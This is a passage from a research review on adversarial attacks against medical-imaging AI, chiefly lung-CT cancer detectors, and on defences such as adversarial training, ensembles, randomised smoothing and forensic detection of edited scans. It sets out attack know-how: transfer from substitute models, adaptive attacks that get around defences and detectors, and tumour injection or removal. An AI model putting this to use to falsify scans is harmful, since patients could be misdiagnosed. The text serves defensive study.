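Retraining had mixed results as a defence. The researchers retrained Inception-v3 on images carrying universal perturbations, then computed a new pattern against the retrained network, and repeated this cycle for a total of five rounds. For chest X-rays, the share of changed answers fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but this overstates the improvement because the network now called most attacked X-rays normal, whatever they showed. The success rate of patterns designed to produce a chosen answer fell from about 95% to 50%, the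 rate expected without an attack. For retinal scans, the share of changed answers fell from 70.2% to 13.1%, but for skin photographs it fell only from 92.2% to 82.1%. The paper's abstract reports that retraining helped "in only very few cases", a more negative summary than these figures support.

An earlier experiment on chest X-rays gave a better result. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, attacked COVID-Net, an open model that distinguishes COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. A universal perturbation caused it to misclassify 87.4% of the test images, mostly as COVID-19. After five rounds of retraining, a newly computed perturbation caused errors on 22.1%, and the model was wrong on about 10% without any attack. The retrained model still misclassified 45% of the attacked images of other pneumonia, and the test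 set had only 231 images.

An attacker may not need medical images to make a universal pattern. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that patterns computed from ordinary photographs fooled medical networks pretrained on photographs, including one for chest X-rays. Keeping patients' scans private therefore doesn't rule out this attack, though the attacker still needs a model to compute the pattern on.

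### Transfer between lung-CT models

A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 of whether perturbations transfer between three-dimensional CT models, and none of the studies above attacked a commercial product. The newest test on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), adds little. It reports that perturbations transferred between seven networks on four kinds of two-dimensional image, including chest X-rays, with success rates of about 81% for most methods. But the networks were trained on ImageNet photographs and not retrained for the medical tasks, and the study counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success. Such networks would probably have been wrong on most images without an attack, which would explain why the success rate was almost unrelated to the size of the perturbation. A combined attack reached 92.3%, but it seems to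 have included the target model among its substitutes.

For lung screening, then, the best guide to whether an attack will transfer is how much the substitute and target models have in common. Someone imitating AVIEW could train a substitute on the same public LUNA16 scans but would have to guess the architecture. In Bortsova and colleagues' chest X-ray test, an attack built on a substitute with the same training data but a different architecture lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.64, a much weaker effect than that of a white-box attack. A company that adds private scans to its training data or designs its own network gives its model less in common with a substitute.

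Shared pretrained encoders, the parts of networks that turn scans into features, pose a greater risk. If several companies built products on one public encoder, an attacker could download it and compute perturbations against the features those products use. A product that adapted Sybil's public weights would probably inherit some of its weaknesses. Li and colleagues' findings suggest that a substitute trained on labelled nodules would be a poor match for a foundation model pretrained on unlabelled scans. That mismatch offers no protection if the foundation model itself is public.

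Publishing a model hardened by adversarial training could also help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 image networks and found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transferred better than those computed on ordinary ones, possibly because adversarial training leaves a network with features that more models share. The comparison used an epsilon of 16, presumably out of 255, about six times the perturbation size that Bortsova and colleagues could already see in X-rays.

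Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to avoid standard architectures, pretraining and public data where they can do so without losing much accuracy, and to keep the details of their design private. They still support publishing how a system was evaluated. These measures make it harder for an attacker to build a good substitute model, but they don't remove the target model's vulnerability. Medical models also often rely on pretraining and public data for their accuracy.

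Transfer is harder to rely on when an attacker wants to change one particular patient's result. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular perturbation would transfer to an unseen model. A perturbation that works on 40% of scans may be good enough for someone falsifying results in bulk, but someone targeting a single patient would have to alter the file without knowing whether it will fool the software. If they removed a nodule from the scan instead, they could check by eye beforehand that the removal was well made.

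## Does adversarial training protect lung-cancer models?

Adversarial training makes small perturbations much less effective against the lung-nodule models researchers have tried it on. It is unclear how much it would help against an attacker who knows about the training, because the lung-CT studies don't clearly report such a test. Adversarial training can't protect against a convincing generated nodule, because a good detector should report anything that looks like a real one.

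### One training step

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to reduce its average error. Adversarial training instead reduces the error on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the limit epsilon:

min over θ: E[max over |δ| ≤ ε: L(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

Here E is the average over the training images, and y is the correct label of the original image x. The maximum represents the attacker looking for the most damaging perturbation δ, and the minimum represents the developer adjusting the parameters in response.

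*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical training step. The software takes a batch of 64 images with their correct labels, holds the network's parameters fixed and runs ten steps of PGD on each image. It then adds the network's error on the original images to its error on the attacked ones, using the correct labels for both, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. For the next batch, it computes new perturbations against the adjusted network. Adversarial training takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training, which is a serious drawback for three-dimensional scans.

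In the linear classifier from the earlier sections, an attacker can move the logit by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, so a weight is worth keeping only if its voxel helps the classifier more than the attacker can hurt it by changing that voxel. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weights of fragile features, such as the 2 HU density difference from the previous section, towards zero and keeps those of robust ones. Fragile features help the model classify unaltered scans, so discarding them can make it less accurate on those scans.

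Han and colleagues derive a similar result for deep networks. For a small epsilon, the worst-case error is roughly the ordinary error plus epsilon times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, plus a curvature term. Training on attacked images therefore flattens the error around each image, and too much flattening can hide real differences between classes.

### The Siemens experiment

Liu and colleagues, at Siemens Healthineers, ran the most detailed test on lung CT. They trained a two-stage nodule detector on 6,488 scans from LUNA16, the NLST and the company's own collection. They then retrained only the second stage, which decides whether each candidate is a nodule.

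They used PGD to make three kinds of training example: 389,280 hard synthetic nodules, made with the code search described in the first section; 22,169 real nodules, perturbed so that the detector would miss them; and 100,000 patches of pure noise, optimised until the detector reported a nodule. They labelled the first two kinds "nodule" and the noise "no nodule", and mixed all three with ordinary examples.

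The table gives the retrained stage's mean confidence that a patch contains a nodule, which should be high in the first two result columns and low in the last two. Poisson noise, which imitates the random variation in X-ray measurements, served as a non-adversarial comparison.

| Added to the training data | Real nodules | Attacked nodules | Optimised noise | Attacked lung without a nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
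| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Hard synthetic nodules | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Perturbations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Poisson noise | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The first row also shows that a network's uncertainty estimate isn't a sufficient defence. The baseline already had an output designed to express uncertainty, yet it predicted with high confidence that optimised noise contained nodules.

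Liu and colleagues also tested the detector on unaltered scans, using 174 difficult scans from the company's collection and 272 NLST scans chosen to match the mix of patients in screening. Three radiologists had to agree on each nodule. The detection score is the average sensitivity at seven false-alarm rates, from one per eight scans to eight per scan. On the NLST scans, the score rose from 83.6% to 87.9% after training with hard synthetic nodules, 85.6% with perturbations and 86.3% with Poisson noise. On the difficult scans, it rose from 88.9% to 91.2%, 90.1% and 92.0%, respectively.

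Hard synthetic nodules improved sensitivity mainly when the detector was allowed few false alarms. At one false alarm per eight NLST scans, sensitivity rose from 53.7% to 74.4%, but at eight false alarms per scan it fell slightly, from 95.7% to 94.8%. The NLST benchmark has only 131 nodules, and the confidence intervals for the average scores overlap widely (74.2% to 91.9% for the baseline, 81.2% to 93.9% with hard synthetic nodules). The results therefore give little reason to prefer perturbations to Poisson noise for improving ordinary detection.

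### Would a new attack get through?

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. The simplest one against a retrained network is to run PGD again using the new parameters. The Siemens figures don't appear to come from such a test. Liu and colleagues computed all their training attacks, and the test attacks on lung tissue without nodules, against the baseline network. They don't say which network they attacked to produce the test nodules.

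The results suggest that the attack again targeted the baseline network. After training on perturbations, the network's mean confidence was 0.91 both with and without the attack. PGD aimed directly at the retrained network should have lowered it at least a little. If the attack did target the baseline, the experiment shows that perturbations made for the baseline transfer poorly to the retrained network, which is a much easier test to pass than a direct attack.

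The Poisson results suggest the same. Training on ordinary random noise prevented about 87% of the drop in confidence on attacked nodules, and on attacked lung tissue it worked better than training on perturbations. Yet the same network handled strong Poisson noise hardly better than the baseline did, with a mean confidence of 0.80 compared with 0.78, so it probably hadn't become tolerant of noise in general. Retraining may simply have changed the network's weaknesses so that the old attack worked less well. Not every kind of retraining does this, since confidence on attacked nodules reached only 0.37 after training on hard synthetic nodules.

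Liu and colleagues report that they could still attack their retrained networks, but found it hard to avoid visible artefacts. This suggests some robustness, though they give no figures. However, the detector's first stage remained unprotected, so an attacker could still hide a nodule by attacking that stage. Siemens described the work as research that was not commercially available, so it does not show whether the company's products have this protection.

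*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) studies a model that stands in for a human reader when engineers compare scan settings. The researchers generate new attacks throughout training rather than relying on a fixed pool of old ones. They protect either classification alone or both classification and localisation, to check whether protecting one task affects the other. The same question arises for a two-stage nodule detector.

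Even PGD against the right network can give a falsely reassuring result if the gradient is misleading. Suppose a defence rounds every voxel to the nearest 50 HU before the network receives the scan. A tiny change usually doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But with a limit of 5.6 HU, an attacker can push about 11% of voxels past a rounding boundary in the direction they want. Each of those voxels' rounded values then changes by 50 HU, so the average change across the scan is still 5.6 HU, and the linear classifier's logit would move as far as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient.

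Testing only with PGD can greatly overestimate a network's accuracy under attack. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on small photographs from CIFAR-10, giving clean and attacked images equal weight. With an epsilon of about 0.03, the network classified 49.8% of images correctly under PGD but only 7.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks that includes one requiring no gradient.

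### Retrained nodule classifiers and ensembles

Joel and colleagues retrained their lung-nodule classifier on equal numbers of original and PGD-attacked images. At an epsilon of 0.002, its accuracy under PGD rose from 26.9% to 67.7%, still below the 75.4% it had achieved on unaltered images before retraining. The same retraining raised accuracy under attack to 63.4% for mammograms and 87.2% for brain MRI. These figures come from the preprint's table. The gains stated in the preprint's text for CT and MRI are larger than the table supports.

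The 67.7% accuracy may slightly overstate the protection, because the attack probably turned some wrong answers into right ones, as it had before retraining. If retraining left the accuracy on unaltered images at 75.4%, and the attack reversed right and wrong answers equally often, it would have reversed about 15% of all answers, compared with 95% before retraining. Retraining would then still have stopped most of the attacks, but an attacker who knew the diagnosis and reversed only the correct answers would have brought the accuracy down to about 64%.

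The test was also fairly easy, because Joel and colleagues trained the CT model on perturbations of up to 0.003 but measured these accuracies at 0.002. They found that protection weakened as the attack grew larger. Training on very small perturbations helped less, while training on overly large ones prevented the model from learning, so it did badly on both clean and attacked images. A developer therefore has to choose a maximum perturbation size (epsilon) in advance, and an attacker can exceed it.

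After retraining, PGD remained slightly more damaging than FGSM, with accuracies of 67.7% under PGD and 70.8% under FGSM. This is mildly reassuring, because a one-step attack like FGSM beating PGD would have suggested that the gradient was misleading, but all three attacks in the study depend on the gradient. The lung classifier has none of the normalisation layers that Zhang and colleagues studied, so the collapse they found might not occur here, but only a stronger attack could show this.

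Paul and colleagues combined adversarial training with an ensemble of networks that started from different random weights. On nodules from the NLST, the combination was 82.3% accurate after an FGSM attack and 81.4% after a one-pixel attack, while the individual networks were roughly 75% to 76% accurate without an attack. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because an ensemble is often more accurate than its members even without an attack. The study's abstract gives neither the ensemble's accuracy on clean images nor the network the researchers used to compute the attacks.

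The choice of network matters because a perturbation made for one network in the ensemble may not fool the others. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on medical imaging understanding systems*, a patent by Paul, Goldgof and colleagues (2023), describes an ensemble that combines the networks' probabilities into one. An attacker with access to every network could calculate the gradient of that combined output.

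The linear example shows roughly how much an ensemble would help. Assume an ensemble averages the logits of three classifiers whose weights are all the same size, and the weights of any two have the same sign in 60% of voxels. A perturbation computed on one member moves the average by 47% of the shift it causes in that member alone. A perturbation computed on all three moves the average by 60% of that shift. The attacker would therefore need to change each voxel by about 9.3 HU instead of 5.6 to cause the original shift. Each added network helps less, because the members share some weaknesses. Even with unlimited networks, the attacker would need only about 2.2 times the original change.

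### What does it cost on ordinary scans?

Almost all the scans in a screening programme will be genuine, so even a small loss of accuracy on them matters. Suppose retraining made a model miss one more cancer in every hundred on unaltered scans, but find 60 more in every hundred on attacked scans. The retrained model would find more cancers overall only if attackers had altered more than about 1.6% of the scans of patients with cancer. A hospital might still want the protection for patients whom someone targets, but the model would miss more cancers in other patients.

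*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) states that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Liu and colleagues saw no such loss in their detector. They suggest that nodules may be simple enough for a network to learn both clean and attacked examples. Another possibility is that their fixed pool of attacks was easier to learn than new attacks at every training step, which would reduce both the loss of accuracy and the protection.

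Han and colleagues tried to avoid the loss by changing batch normalisation, a step that puts the signals inside a network on a common scale. For a signal x, it computes

γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in the current batch, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns. Han and colleagues gave the network two complete sets of these values, one for clean images and one for attacked images. The two kinds of image share all the other parameters.

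Han and colleagues tested this dual batch normalisation on 6,691 two-dimensional CT patches from LUNA16, 3,081 slices of knee MRI and 191,027 chest X-rays. Ordinary adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the CT and MRI images, and lowered it less on the much larger X-ray collection. With dual normalisation, the AUC, sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly from those of a normally trained network. LUNA16 has several times as many CT patches in this test as labelled nodules, so many patches must show the same nodule as another patch. The patches were split at random, and if slices of one nodule ended up in both the training and test sets, all the CT models would look more accurate than they are. The main demonstration of robustness used X-rays rather than CT.

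The adversarially trained networks also relied more on the disease itself. Six radiologists rated maps of the pixels that most affected each answer, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). For CT, the average rating rose from 0.47 with normal training to 2.32 with adversarial training and 2.50 with dual normalisation. A model that relies less on irrelevant objects, such as the ECG electrodes that raised one of Sybil's scores, could be safer even without an attacker. Nobody appears to have tried adversarial training with Sybil.

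The difficulty with dual normalisation comes when someone uses the model, because the software has to choose one set of values without knowing whether the scan has been attacked. Zhang and colleagues measured the consequences on CIFAR-10:

| Normalisation used for testing | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| One set for all images | 88.1% | 7.0% |
| Two sets, using the one for attacked images | 82.8% | 46.2% |
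| Two sets, using the one for clean images | 94.9% | 0.1% |

The network was highly accurate with one set of values and robust with the other, but never both. If the same holds for CT, a hospital using the clean set would keep the accuracy that Han and colleagues report but lose nearly all the protection. The software could check each scan for signs of an attack and choose a set accordingly, but an attacker could then try to fool that check as well.

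### Can a developer guarantee the answer?

A certified defence proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer for a particular image. Its guarantee holds against adaptive attacks too, because it doesn't depend on which attacks the developers tried. Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable version. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. If a fraction p of the noisy copies receives that answer, the guaranteed radius is

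R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels or voxels, instead of limiting each change separately. In practice the software estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small stated chance of being wrong, and the software gives no answer when the copies disagree too much.

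*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a guaranteed accuracy of 49% on ImageNet photographs for changes with a total size of up to about 0.5. For a colour photograph 224 pixels wide, that limit works out to only about a third of a grey level per value if the attacker changes every value equally.

A CT volume makes the problem harder. With noise of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, and 75% of the copies in agreement, the radius is 0.17. This guarantees the answer only against changes of about 0.46 HU per voxel when spread over the 262,144 voxels of the cube in the linear example. Even if 99% of the copies agreed, the limit would be 1.6 HU, well below the 5.6 HU of the example attack. The added noise would have a standard deviation of 350 HU. A model might still detect a nodule by averaging over the nodule's voxels, but it would lose much of the fine detail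 that helps distinguish cancer from a benign nodule.

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, lessen this drawback by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before another network outlines the organs. They tested the method on chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images. On one set of X-rays, as the radius rose from 0.17 to 0.67, the guaranteed overlap with the correct outline (1 is perfect) fell only from 0.95 to 0.90 for the lungs, but from 0.78 to 0.28 for the much smaller collarbones. The larger drop for small structures is a bad sign for lung nodules. No one appears to have published a certified result for a lung-CT screening model.

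### Why it doesn't stop a generated nodule

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing both rely on the correct answer staying the same within a small distance of the original scan. A generated edit falls far outside that distance. Erasing the 12 mm tumour in the previous section's example changes each affected voxel by more than 140 times the 5.6 HU limit. By the distance measure used in randomised smoothing, the change has a size of about 29, while the largest radius that Laousy and colleagues tested was 0.67.

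Developers can't solve this by allowing larger changes in training. If the changes were large enough to add or erase a nodule, the network would have to give the same answer whether or not the nodule was there, which would make it useless as a nodule detector.

Training on synthetic nodules can even make injection easier. Liu and colleagues label them "nodule" because they want the detector to recognise rare shapes. After this training, the network's mean confidence on hard synthetic nodules rose from 0.53 to 0.88, so an attacker who inserted such a nodule into a patient's scan would be more likely to cause a false alarm. Labelling the synthetic nodules "no nodule" instead would train the network to detect traces of editing, but it might then reject real nodules that resembled the synthetic ones.

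*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) extends adversarial training to images altered by a diffusion model. The researchers add the altered X-rays to the training data with their original labels and retrain the classifier. This makes sense if the disease is still visible after the change. But if the diffusion model has erased a tumour completely, the classifier is trained to report cancer in an image that no longer shows the tumour. It could learn to do so only from signs elsewhere in the chest or from traces left by the editing.

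## Can software recognise a manipulated scan?

Software can often distinguish manipulated scans from genuine ones in the laboratory, even when it was not trained on edits from the generator used. Researchers have tested this much less on compressed or resampled images, or against an attacker who knows about the detector. Even an accurate detector may not be useful, because manipulated scans may be rare. If one scan in 100,000 were altered, a detector that matched the better experimental results in a hospital would raise about a thousand false alarms for every altered scan it caught.

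Adversarial perturbations and generated edits leave different traces, so they call for different detectors.

### Detecting adversarial perturbations

An invisible perturbation may still push a neural network's deep features, its internal representation of the image, to values that ordinary images rarely produce. A second, simpler classifier can learn to detect these unusual values. Ma and colleagues reported in the 2019 version of *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that such detectors reached an AUC above 0.98 on three collections of medical images. Detectors trained on one attack also worked well on others.

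In their 2023 follow-up, Joel and colleagues tested the idea on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. They compared five detectors. Two were complete image networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet-121. The other three applied logistic regression, a random forest or a support vector machine to deep features from a DenseNet-121. They trained all five on clean images and images attacked with BIM, then tested them on clean images mixed with images attacked by FGSM, PGD or BIM. The table gives the share of images each detector labelled correctly at an epsilon of 0.004, compared with about 50% for guessing.

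| Detector | CT, FGSM | CT, PGD | CT, BIM | Mammography, PGD | Brain MRI, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.3% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression | 95.1% | 94.1% | 87.6% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
| Support vector machine | 93.5% | 92.6% | 86.9% | 74.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest | 93.9% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

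On CT, all five detectors did slightly better on two attacks they had not seen, FGSM and PGD, than on BIM, the attack used in training. This is a mild test because the three attacks are closely related. The result also did not hold for every detector on brain MRI. ResNet50 labelled 90.0% of MRI images correctly under PGD but only 73.3% under FGSM, while the random forest reached 96.5% under FGSM.

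Changing the attack strength (epsilon) mattered more. Detection improved as epsilon rose, and the detectors often missed very small perturbations. Training on weaker attacks helped the detectors find them, until the clean and attacked images were too similar for the detectors to learn anything. Joel and colleagues consider the missed perturbations less dangerous because they change fewer of the classifier's answers. That is true on average, but in their earlier experiment even tiny perturbations changed the answer for the most vulnerable CT images. Someone trying to alter one borderline patient's result can therefore use a perturbation that these detectors are likely to miss.

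The study also compared detection with adversarial training. On the mixed set of clean and attacked CT images, the classifier's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 75.6% with the ResNet detector, 75.8% with adversarial training and 77.6% with both. These figures aren't quite comparable because the calculation excludes attacked images that the detector catches, so near-perfect detection restores the classifier's ordinary accuracy of 75.4%. Patients whose images are rejected still need a diagnosis, whereas an adversarially trained classifier classifies every image.

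The attacks in this experiment targeted only the classifier, not the detector. *Medical Aegis* (2021) reports that an attack completely bypassed the leading detectors for medical images by making the deep features of the altered image mimic those of a clean one. The paper's proposed defence kept an AUC above 0.90 against most attackers who knew all its parameters, and above 0.95 against conventional attacks.

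A detector with an AUC of 0.90 can still miss most attacked images when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. Suppose its scores for clean and attacked images follow two normal distributions of equal width. If only 1% of clean images raise an alarm, the detector would catch about 30% of the attacked ones.

### What traces does a generated edit leave?

Forensic software for photographs often looks for the regular patterns left by a camera's internal processing and by JPEG compression, which a pasted region can interrupt. Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) point out in *M3DSYNTH* that CT offers much less of this evidence, because the slices don't come from a camera and hospitals don't usually compress them.

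Many generators build an image by repeatedly enlarging a coarse grid of numbers into a finer one, which can leave a faint regular pattern. The pattern shows up in the image's frequency spectrum, which measures how much of the image is broad shapes (low frequencies) and how much is fine detail (high frequencies). In their work on CTForensics, Li and colleagues found that the spectrum of genuine CT slices was concentrated at low frequencies and faded smoothly. Generated slices had streaks along the axes, radial patterns or uneven fine detail, depending on the generator. A local edit may also leave a seam, or noise that doesn't match the surrounding tissue. Changing the reconstruction kernel alters noise and fine detail too, so a forensic detector has to distinguish this from tampering.

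Zingarini and colleagues showed that the traces in photographs and CT have little in common. They tested a detector on edited regions of lung CT after it had recognised generated photographs almost perfectly when the generator was familiar. Its accuracy on CT was between 44.5% and 52.0%, no better than guessing. Retraining on edited CT raised this to between 91.6% and 99.5%, but accuracy on photographs fell to chance. The network's design therefore worked for CT once it was trained on edited CT. The test was easier than a hospital's task because the researchers gave the detector the location of the suspect region.

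Retraining doesn't always work so well. Li, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, trained five detectors designed for photographs or faces on six kinds of medical image together. These detectors were between 51.4% and 74.7% accurate on CT, against 92.7% for the researchers' own detector, designed for medical images. The CT images were wholly generated slices of the body from neck to pelvis, all from one generator, so the result is weak evidence of how well detectors would recognise a small edit in a lung.

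### Edited lung scans from an unfamiliar generator

An attacker can choose a generator that the detector's developers never had. Zingarini and colleagues built M3Dsynth to test this. It contains 8,577 altered versions of scans from LIDC-IDRI, made with three generators: CT-GAN, a CycleGAN and a diffusion model. Of these, 6,238 are injections, most of which enlarge a small nodule, and 2,339 are removals, which shrink a large nodule to less than 8 mm. The edits misled an existing malignancy classifier, roughly swapping its scores for benign and malignant nodules.

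The researchers then trained six detectors on edits from one generator at a time and tested them on edits from all three. No patient's scans appeared in both the training and test sets. They set each detector's threshold so that 1% of genuine scans would raise a false alarm. The table shows the percentage of altered scans detected, as a range across the different pairs of generators.

| Detector | Generator used in training | Unseen generator |
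|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 99.4–100% | 89.1–99.9% |
| ManTraNet | 99.7–100% | 87.3–100% |
| MVSS-Net | 95.8–99.3% | 67.4–97.9% |
| Xception | 96.9–99.8% | 37.8–97.7% |
| U-Net | 93.1–96.8% | 29.2–91.1% |
| HP-FCN | 33.6–52.0% | 28.9–51.4% |

All six detectors did worst when trained on diffusion edits and tested on CycleGAN edits. TruFor, which combines the image with a learned "fingerprint" of its noise, still found 89.1% of the edits in this test, while Xception, a general-purpose image network, found 37.8%. Detectors can therefore perform equally well on the kind of edits they were trained on but very differently on other kinds.

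The threshold also has to be chosen carefully, because ManTraNet's accuracy was only 53% to 57% at a standard threshold of 0.5. A scan's score is the highest score of any of its slices, so one odd slice in a genuine scan can cause a false alarm. A hospital would have to set the threshold using its own genuine scans, and probably set it again after changing scanners or kernels.

Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, propose a detector designed for this kind of test. It cuts each slice into overlapping patches 64 pixels wide and turns each patch n into a list of features hₙ. It then computes a weight αₙ for each patch and combines them into a description of the slice:

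φ = Σ αₙhₙ

A second set of weights, βₖ, combines the descriptions of 32 neighbouring slices in the same way, and a final layer turns the result into a probability of tampering. An edit occupies a tiny part of a scan, but the weights let a few suspicious patches count for more than thousands of ordinary ones. Replacing the weights with plain averages lowered the AUC from 0.920 to 0.749, although that version also lacked information about each slice's position.

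The AUC of 0.920 is the mean over twelve tests, each of which trained the detector on one source of edited scans and tested it on another. The sources were the three parts of M3Dsynth and the scans that Mirsky and colleagues altered with CT-GAN in 2019. The next-best detector in the comparison averaged 0.829.

That lead is doubtful because Pontorno and colleagues' baseline results conflict with those of Zingarini and colleagues. Both groups trained TruFor on M3Dsynth's CT-GAN edits and tested it on the dataset's diffusion edits. Pontorno and colleagues report an AUC of 0.849. Zingarini and colleagues found that TruFor detected 99.9% of the altered scans with 1% false alarms, which requires an AUC of at least 0.989. The two groups must have trained or tested TruFor differently. If the figures from Zingarini and colleagues are right, TruFor does about as well as HexMIL on M3Dsynth.

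The twelve tests also suggest that other differences between datasets can be harder for HexMIL than a change of generator. Within M3Dsynth, its AUC on unseen generators averaged 0.959. When the 2019 scans were used for training or testing, the average fell to 0.881. One part of M3Dsynth uses the same CT-GAN design as the 2019 scans, but HexMIL trained on that part still did better on M3Dsynth's diffusion edits (0.993) than on the 2019 scans (0.884).

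A likely reason is that the M3Dsynth researchers used the same processing with all three generators. They rescaled each cube of tissue and adjusted its brightness before the generator altered it, then reversed both steps and blended the result into the scan. A detector could learn the traces of this processing and appear to generalise to new generators. An attacker who wrote their own software would leave different traces. All the scans also come from LIDC-IDRI, and Pontorno and colleagues say that tests on scans from other hospitals and with other scan settings are still needed.

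Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues (2025), including Mirsky, developed another approach, *Back-in-Time Diffusion*, which doesn't train on fakes. It treats the scan as a slightly noisy image, runs a diffusion model backwards for one step and measures how much the result differs from the scan. Tissue that doesn't fit what the model learned should produce a larger difference. The method has a serious gap for screening, however. According to Pontorno and colleagues, it works well for injected tumours but poorly for removed ones, because the tissue that fills the hole is statistically close to healthy lung.

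### Can the software show where the edit is?

If software flags only the scan as a whole, a radiologist still has to search hundreds of slices for the edit. A model that classifies scans well can still fail to locate the edit. When Pontorno and colleagues replaced HexMIL's weights with self-attention, a method that mixes information between patches, the AUC rose slightly, from 0.920 to 0.935, but the map of suspicious regions became meaningless.

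Researchers usually measure how accurately a model locates an edit by intersection over union (IoU), the volume shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total volume they cover together. Self-attention reduced HexMIL's mean IoU from 42.4% to 1.6%. A correctly sized box would score about 42.4% if it were 6.5 mm to one side of a 16 mm edit. In a simpler test, the most suspicious point on HexMIL's map fell inside the edit about 71% of the time. That would often be enough to show a radiologist where to compare the scan with an earlier one.

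When an edit comes from a generator that was not used in training, detectors' ability to locate the edit drops more than their ability to classify the scan. In tests by Zingarini and colleagues, TruFor's mean IoU was 81% to 83% on edits from the generator used in training but averaged about 63% on edits from the others. TruFor's training used the exact outlines of the edits. Pontorno and colleagues say that HexMIL needs only a label for each whole scan, but its first training stage also uses the nodule's position to pick out the altered slices.

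### Generated slices and text-guided edits

CTForensics covers ten generators, compared with three in M3Dsynth. Li and colleagues trained a detector on 23,000 genuine slices and 23,000 from a single generator, HA-GAN, then tested it on slices from HA-GAN and nine unseen generators. Its mean accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 86.5% for FreqNet, the best existing detector. It classifies single slices and doesn't locate edits.

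The results most relevant to tampering come from only two of the ten sources, CT-GAN and the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, which contain tumours added to or removed from real scans. The new detector's accuracy was 89.8% on the first and 91.1% on the second, while FreqNet reached 98.5% and 97.9%. FreqNet's mean accuracy across all ten sources was lower because it did barely better than chance on two generators of whole slices. The new detector nearly always gave the edited slices higher scores than the genuine ones, so a better threshold might remove most of its errors.

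Even these results may overstate the detector's accuracy. All the genuine slices come from one collection, CT-RATE, but the edited ones began as scans from elsewhere, so the detector could partly be recognising the source of a slice instead of the edit. It also shrinks each image to 128 pixels across. If the originals were whole slices 512 pixels wide, a 12 mm tumour would be only about four pixels wide after shrinking, and subtle traces of editing could be lost. A fairer test would compare edited slices with untouched slices from the same scanners.

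Attackers may no longer need a specialised medical generator. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten image editors, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-Image, to add or remove disease from written instructions. Their 90,000 images are chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, with no CT. They trained a vision-language model to mark a suspicious region, explain what is wrong with it, and then give a verdict.

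The detector classified 99.2% of images correctly when its training included all ten editors. When the researchers left four editors out of training, accuracy fell to 93.9%, but the test images still included edits from the other six. If the detector remained as accurate as before on those six, it detected only about 86% to 88% of the edits from the four unseen editors. It also labelled 7.1% of genuine images as fake, up from 0.8%. When the researchers separately trained it without any examples of added lesions, it still detected 93.4% of them.

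The marked regions were rough, with an IoU of about 25% or less for half of the correctly detected fakes. Marking and explaining a region didn't make the verdict more accurate, since a version trained only to answer "real" or "fake" scored 99.4%. The explanation may still help a doctor check an alarm.

### Compression, resampling and adaptive attackers

Hospitals resample scans when they move them between systems, and an attacker can blur or compress an edited image. Both can weaken the fine detail that forensic detectors depend on. The main experiments on M3Dsynth, HexMIL and MedForge don't test how these changes affect detection, so CTForensics provides the best evidence for CT.

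Li and colleagues tested their detector on slices that they blurred, compressed, cropped and enlarged, or added noise to. Its mean accuracy stayed between 93.4% and 96.0%, and they report an average drop of one percentage point. However, they altered each slice with a probability of one half, so the drop on the altered slices was about twice as large. With added noise, for example, accuracy on those slices was probably around 91%. Training had also included blurred and JPEG-compressed slices, which made those two tests easier. FreqNet, which had done better on tumour edits, was easier to disrupt. Blurring lowered its mean accuracy from 86.5% to 75.9%, or to roughly 65% on the blurred slices.

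An adaptive attacker, who tries to evade the forensic detector, poses a harder problem. The detector is usually a neural network, so it can have the same weakness to perturbations as a screening model. An attacker could add a perturbation to an edited scan so that the detector accepts it, or train the generator against the detector, much as a GAN trains its generator against the discriminator. None of the main experiments on generated edits described here includes such an attacker, and Zingarini and colleagues leave adversarial attacks on the detectors to future work. Their high detection rates therefore apply to scans edited without any attempt to evade forensic software.

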